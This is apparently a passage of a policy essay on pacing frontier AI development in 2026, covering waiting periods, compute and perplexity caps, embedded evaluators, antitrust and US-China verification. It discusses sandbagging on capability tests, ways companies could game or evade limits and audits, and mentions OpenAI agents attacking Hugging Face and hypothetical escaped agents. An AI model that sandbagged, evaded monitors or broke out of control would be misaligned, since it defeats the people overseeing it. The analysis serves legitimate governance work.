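Some evidence supports the effect. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. In 2026 Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access, and the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the industry. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others to act, since they were all responding to the same dangers and political pressure.

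The race to the top is limited because quick, visible safety practices spread more easily than long delays. A company can publish a safety framework without losing much time. If it paused for six months, it could lose its place at the frontier, and it would be unlikely to attract enough recruits or customers to make up for that. Anthropic's own decision to drop its pause commitment is good evidence of this limit. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development alone without help from regulators.

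Critics can also object that a company has to help speed up the race to influence it. Amodei accepts that this is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field, as OpenAI did with o1. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

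In the earlier example, three developers with independent 5 percent risks of causing a catastrophe had a combined risk of about 14.3 percent. Adding a fourth, more careful developer with a 2 percent risk would raise the total to about 16 percent. By this rough calculation, the fourth developer would make the world safer overall only if its example led the other three to reduce their risks from 5 percent to less than about 4.4 percent each. That seems achievable for an influential company. But if its presence also sped up the development of dangerous systems and left everyone less time for alignment, it would have to reduce its rivals' risks by more than that to offset the added danger.

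## What coordinated pacing would limit, and how it would be measured

Companies willing to slow down if their rivals do still have to agree on what "slower" means. They could limit the chips they use for research, the ability of the models they train, or the use of those models to build new ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring.

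Under Amodei's definition of pacing, training continues as long as companies take time for safety. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a set capability level. Under Forethought's definition, research would run below full speed while companies kept deploying their models. Leicht's definition is the broadest, since he would let governments choose a faster pace as well as a slower one.

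A company can meet one of these definitions but not another. A developer that doubles its safety staff and finishes all its checks without changing its schedule meets Amodei's definition but not the AI Futures Project's, because the model arrives when it would have anyway. If a developer instead delays a public release by six months while its own researchers use the model, customers would see a slowdown, but research would continue at full speed.

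The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted an international effort, with US support, to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they left pacing undefined. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

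Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories included four other Anthropic co-founders; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that senior staff wanted the option of slowing down, but not that they supported any particular limit.

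### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

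In November Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers would test the models, and could block both releases and internal training.
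3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both positions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls liability a vital tool but agrees with Amodei that it can't ensure safety alone.

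After the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A law would address part of this objection, because officials would enforce the limits. But the leading company could still benefit from rules that made it harder for others to catch up, so lawmakers should be wary of letting it write the thresholds.

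### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. During that time, it won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

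Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company hasn't promised to keep them.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would speed up research, since researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by seven. If it would make research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay it by 81 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly while AI is a modest help, and much more if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

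A wait also limits how often self-improvement can repeat. If each generation of models needs help from the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four, even if training takes no time.

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made them "significantly more capable". It could also exploit the exception for safety work, because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable.

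### Proposals for American rules

The AI Futures Project suggests four kinds of rules for American companies. The simplest is a pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group recommends this only until better rules are ready.

Under a looser rule, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions, to stop them from passing off other work as safety research. A company that mislabeled its work would pay for it and then have to share it with competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published safety experiments, making those experiments less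 useful.

An alternative to these minimums would be a much longer version of Amodei's wait. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. The public might then get to use a model before companies used it to help build the next one.

The group's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The group acknowledges that the limit is very high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1 percent because, in its illustrative scenario, developing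 AI at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and the rule could cut that to around 40 percent without letting China take the lead.

A risk limit would reward a company for using safer methods, even if those methods didn't slow it down. But it would depend on estimates that nobody can check against experience. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute leave less room for either kind of pressure.

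In August, the group was confident that strict pacing should begin by roughly the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI, but its members disagreed about whether to begin immediately. Their median forecasts for when companies would reach that point ranged from 2027 to 2030.

### Research compute

Compute is the easiest of the proposed measures to count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers, while a paced company uses 20 percent and 51 percent. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate,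 in a summary on the AI Futures Project's blog, that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A cap on the share of compute used for research becomes weaker as total compute grows. A company that cut its research share from 66 to 20 percent would use as much compute for research as before once it had 3.3 times as many chips. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this. Neither cap would account for better algorithms, which let researchers achieve more with the same chips, although having less compute for experiments should make such algorithms harder to find.

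Companies could also cheat by labeling capability research as safety work, running experiments on another firm's chips, or training on data that their customers had generated with AI. Dean and Larsen would have each company describe about 30 of the projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If 5 percent of that compute secretly went to capability research, the sample would include at least one disguised project about 79 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent of the time if only 1 percent did. The auditor would still have to recognize the disguised project as capability research.

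Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on what goes into AI research need such disclosures. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that the company isn't running the new model on unmonitored chips.

### Capability tests

Tests measure what a model can do after all its training, which is what developers and the public ultimately care about. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 10-point advance takes about nine months. Halving that rate would lengthen the time to about 17 months.

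The example also shows why a limit should specify a number of points. If self-improvement had doubled the rate to 28 points a year, a promise to go at "half speed" would only restore the old rate, and the same advance would again take nine months.

A score is too imprecise to settle close cases. Gemini 3 Pro's score has an uncertainty range of nearly seven points, equal to about half a year of progress at the old rate, so a company near a limit could plausibly claim to be on either side of it. A company also can't get the score until it has trained the model, which may by then already be dangerous if used or stolen.

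A limit on scores would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks, to bring out hidden ability, and by checking the company's research for signs of sandbagging. Private tests would help too. But even if the company was honest, the model might recognise the test and score low on purpose.

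### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measures that the company wants the public to follow: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first is the most direct sign of recursive self-improvement.

The share of research work done by AI is easy to misread. Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. The speed-up is fivefold at 80 percent, tenfold at 90 percent and twentyfold at 95 percent. A small increase in the share can therefore add more speed than all earlier automation. Real AI systems take time and make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits.

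The share also depends on what a company counts as work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but choosing which experiment to run may matter more than writing the code for it. If the share were capped, a company could have an employee glance at each of the AI's decisions and record it as human work.

Restricting which models may do research would be easier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a "freeze", which would bar companies from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. They think compute caps are about as good as freezes and waiting periods, or slightly better, but would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a freeze or a waiting period has more effect later.

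### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. If it gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 25 percent the loss is 1.39, and at 100 percent it is zero. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

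In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which were measured on company code that the models hadn't seen in training. The other columns convert these figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
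| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Progress on this measure has sped up sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured log-perplexity, and the company admits that its test set is small.

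Perplexity is attractive because it doesn't depend on a list of tasks that models may soon master, and it can signal progress before anyone knows which new abilities will follow. But it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously over that period, mostly through later training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

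### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would not cross the first one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

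Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would similarly limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity as the measure and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Without one, each company would judge its own compliance using a test made from its own private code.

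Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their average losses are 1 and 0.77, so the second looks much closer to a limit of 0.70. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments weren't hard. The companies would also need to use the same test text.

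In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit: it ignores reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap could push them towards riskier methods. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
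|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. The reasoning models, o1 and o3, gained their advantage over GPT-4o after pretraining. Kaplan fears that a cap on loss would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This worry is reasonable because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue high scores.

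Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same ratio held under a cap, a frontier rising 14 points a year would slow to about 7.3 points a year, and a 10-point advance would take about 16 months, or 11 to 24 months across the confidence interval. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

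A determined company could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it could do almost everything a normal model can. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

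Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, if a reasonable third party enforced it and companies could amend it as they found loopholes. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination seems safer, since if a company got around one measure, another would probably still detect it. But it would need a rule for what happens when the measures give different results, or each company could cite whichever one favoured it.

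### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A cap on finished models doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train the next ones. Sytsma uses a six-month doubling rate for software. At that rate, a company that held its models back for a year could do four times as much with the same chips by the end of the year. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang". A rival could steal it, or a company could leave the agreement and very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the agreement.

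Other limits leave an overhang too. Companies that move compute from research to serving customers can move it back. A waiting period leaves companies with capable models that they aren't yet using for research. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would reduce the overhang by limiting both the training of large models and research on better pretraining methods.

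The companies also have to agree on when a limit should end. Pachocki's proposed milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, but developers would still need to know whether the new tool could catch a model that was trying to deceive them. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a strict milestone could make a temporary limit last a very long time, while a vague one would let companies declare success as soon as waiting became too expensive.

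## Making a pacing agreement hold

When a company promises to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, outsiders can't see whether it keeps the promise. Customers see only what it sells, and rivals have reason to suspect that it is cheating. For any limit to hold, somebody has to notice a breach quickly, and the company or country that cheats has to lose more than it gains.

### Evaluators inside the company

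Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. He wants them to confirm that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Outside testers often see only a finished model. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to use it, and talk directly to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. To check a 14-day wait, an evaluator could read the logs of which models worked on which research jobs, then ask researchers whether the logs are complete.

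Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked.

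METR sent six people to Anthropic, which has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic soon used its power to redact. In November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at the company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. In a companion review, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the July models had already crossed an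 early-warning threshold. The evaluators can therefore contradict the company, but readers can't check much of their reasoning.

That may be good enough for an agreement between companies. On 16 November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including METR. An evaluator that works at both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its promises without revealing either's secrets. OpenAI has given less access, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

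#### The banking precedent

Amodei's model is the banking industry, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who is there by invitation has much less power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

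The staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can publish a warning, but they can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. Legal authority to do that would help only if someone used it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

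Karpf also worries about evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same and the money comes from the AI industry's backers, they have a reason to please those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

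There seems to be enough money for good salaries. The full $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture would pay 1,000 evaluators $400,000 a year for five years. The harder problem is who controls the money. Part of Accenture's business is helping clients deploy AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and admits there is no settled system for funding them. Evaluators would depend less on the companies they inspect if all frontier developers had to pay a levy and a public body chose the evaluators.

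Personal ties are harder to remove, because the field is so small that most people with the right expertise will know someone at a leading company. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

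#### What evaluators can verify

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks the talk of verification is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check.

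Her objection is strong against a promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent, but much weaker against a promise to wait 90 days or to cap research compute, because an evaluator can check dates and count chips without knowing how dangerous the model is. This is a reason to begin with simple limits, even if they track the danger less closely.

### Agreements between companies

Proposals for companies to slow down together predate the crisis of 2026. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

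1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. They analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could jointly agree to pause. A single auditor could test the models of every developer that had agreed to pause, or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

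The scheme makes it easier for a company to be honest about a dangerous result, because its competitors have to stop too. But it also means that each company has to stop when another company's model fails a test. If five developers each tested four models a year, and one test in ten gave a false alarm, the industry would stop unnecessarily about twice a year. Companies that expected this would prefer tests their models rarely failed. A shared auditor or a legal requirement would make it harder for them to choose easy tests.

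#### The antitrust problem

Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a particular obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for less. An agreement to hold back better models can look very similar. Felstead (2025) identifies four antitrust concerns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Two companies probably face fairly little legal risk if they share a method for catching deceptive models, but they face much more if they agree on when to release their next models.

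Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. Chatbot subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors. Competitors may lawfully reach the same opinion on their own, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement.

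Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

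Guidance would help companies that fear government action, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing, and plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Felstead therefore also considers new legislation, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. One of those laws already limits damages to actual losses if the partners in a research venture notify the government.

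A simpler way to avoid the problem is for the law to set the limit. Companies that obey a compulsory 90-day wait haven't made an agreement with one another. Legislation, which Amodei turned towards in November, would therefore remove much of the legal risk if Congress passed it.

#### The White House Accord

For now, the main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

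The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they should apply are settled.

The Accord leaves the pace of development to the companies, though it refers to possible later laws or regulations. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The Accord could still help with pacing, because a future speed limit would be much easier to enforce if every frontier developer already had auditors familiar with the company.

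### Who should set the pace

Karpf doesn't want the AI industry to police itself. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He would rather the government use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but, like Karpf, doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

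A version of this argument also appears on the right. Doescher argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) that Anthropic can't afford for the AI industry to lose its effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, and audits and risk assessments do protect the leader to some extent. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while one with $1 billion spends 5 percent. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because it delays a company that has built a significantly more capable model but has little or no effect on a follower that is only catching up. Lawmakers who suspect Anthropic's motives therefore have more reason to worry about audits and risk assessments than about waiting periods.

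The government could set the pace instead, and it has already shown that it can stop a model. Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. But a government that licenses models in secret, as the Trump administration has done, could use the same power to reward its friends.

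Amodei would guard against this by letting officials block models only through a well-defined administrative process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects disputed judgement calls anyway, because the science of risk assessment is so young. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he would still rather have the government make those calls than trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

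Congress could settle some of this by law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Parekh notes, although the president can still veto what they pass.

### Checking what another country is doing

A foreign government can't send auditors into a Chinese or American company without permission, so an international agreement would have to begin with things that are hard to hide. Advanced chips are a good candidate because only a few factories can make them. Governments could keep a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors could compare the register with the factories' output and with the chips they find in data centres.

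Large data centres are also conspicuous. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and such a large power supply is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building, but it would take 100 days to do what the large site does in one. A country could try to link many small sites, but the traffic between them would slow training, and spies could look for that traffic.

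Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, test safeguards or train a successor. One way to check is for the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they arrive at the same model. The developer would not want a rival's inspectors to take away its model or data, so the checks would probably have to run on sealed computers inside its building, a kind of verification that no arms control treaty has relied on.

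Some kinds of cheating would leave almost no trace. A country could hide chips that it acquired before the register began, or steal a finished model, which fits on portable storage. Its researchers could also keep improving their algorithms, which takes some computing power but no large building. At Sytsma's rate, software progress halves the compute needed for a given result every six months. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need 25,000 in a year and about 6,000 in two years, so inspectors who checked only data centres above a fixed threshold would soon miss such runs.

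Inspectors don't have to catch every breach, as long as they catch serious ones early. But if recursive self-improvement speeds up, inspections that were frequent enough in 2026 might be too infrequent a few years later.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have taken only a first step. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The hotline would reduce the danger of war by mistake, but it wouldn't require either government to show the other anything about its research. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first limits on strategic missiles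 until 1972.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but weak. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose rivalry matters most, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

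### Export controls as leverage or obstacle

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims partly support each other. If China has fewer advanced chips, the American lead lasts longer, and American companies have more time to spend on safety. China also has more to gain from a deal if it can get chips in return.

But chip controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to lift them in return for an agreement. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, China gains nothing by accepting inspections. A pact that froze both countries at their current levels would also leave China permanently behind, so Chinese negotiators would almost certainly ask for something in exchange, and access to chips is an obvious request.

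Export controls could also make verification harder in the long run. American and allied companies know roughly how many chips they have sold. They know much less about chips made in Chinese factories, and the controls encourage China to make more of its own. Selling China some chips, on condition that the chips report their location, might give the United States more information than selling none, though it would also give China more computing power.

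The controls also affect trust. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for the AI cold war he says he doesn't want. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year, but Nvidia makes money from every chip it sells. Chinese officials have reason to distrust an offer of restraint from people who also want to keep China behind. An American negotiator would therefore have to explain what China could do to have the controls lifted, though this distrust doesn't make the controls a mistake.

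### Slowing down at home or making a deal first

Lifland and Amodei agree on embedded evaluators, compulsory testing and risk assessments. They disagree mainly about how much the United States can achieve without China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and his second essay mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland himself thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

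The proposed measures would gain much less time than that. Lifland's group used its own model of AI progress to estimate how long each would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
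| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The 60–90 day estimates also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. According to the same group, Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

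Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead. If the lead is seven months, that leaves him five to 17 months short. Tighter export controls might make up some of the difference by slowing China down, but the rest would require China's agreement. Amodei therefore seems to need a deal too, unless he is willing to settle for much less time.

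The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American diplomats would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which the group calls Plan A. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would move to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China and looking for ways to slow China down.

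China might believe an American pause because the United States would be giving up some of its lead by pausing first. But arms control talks are slow. The first American and Soviet missile limits took about two and a half years to negotiate, and New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took about one. A seven-month lead could disappear before a deal was reached. China would catch up more slowly if American companies released nothing new for it to copy, but it could still learn plenty from the models of 2026. It might also drag out the talks on purpose.

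Amodei rejects a pause because of this danger. His approach avoids it but gives China little reason to slow down, because American companies would still be moving ahead. A government unsure which approach to take could begin talks immediately while introducing domestic limits, and offer to tighten those limits if China adopted similar ones. Its domestic auditors and tests would also be useful in a treaty, since China would want proof that American companies were complying.

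### Sharing the benefits instead of giving them up

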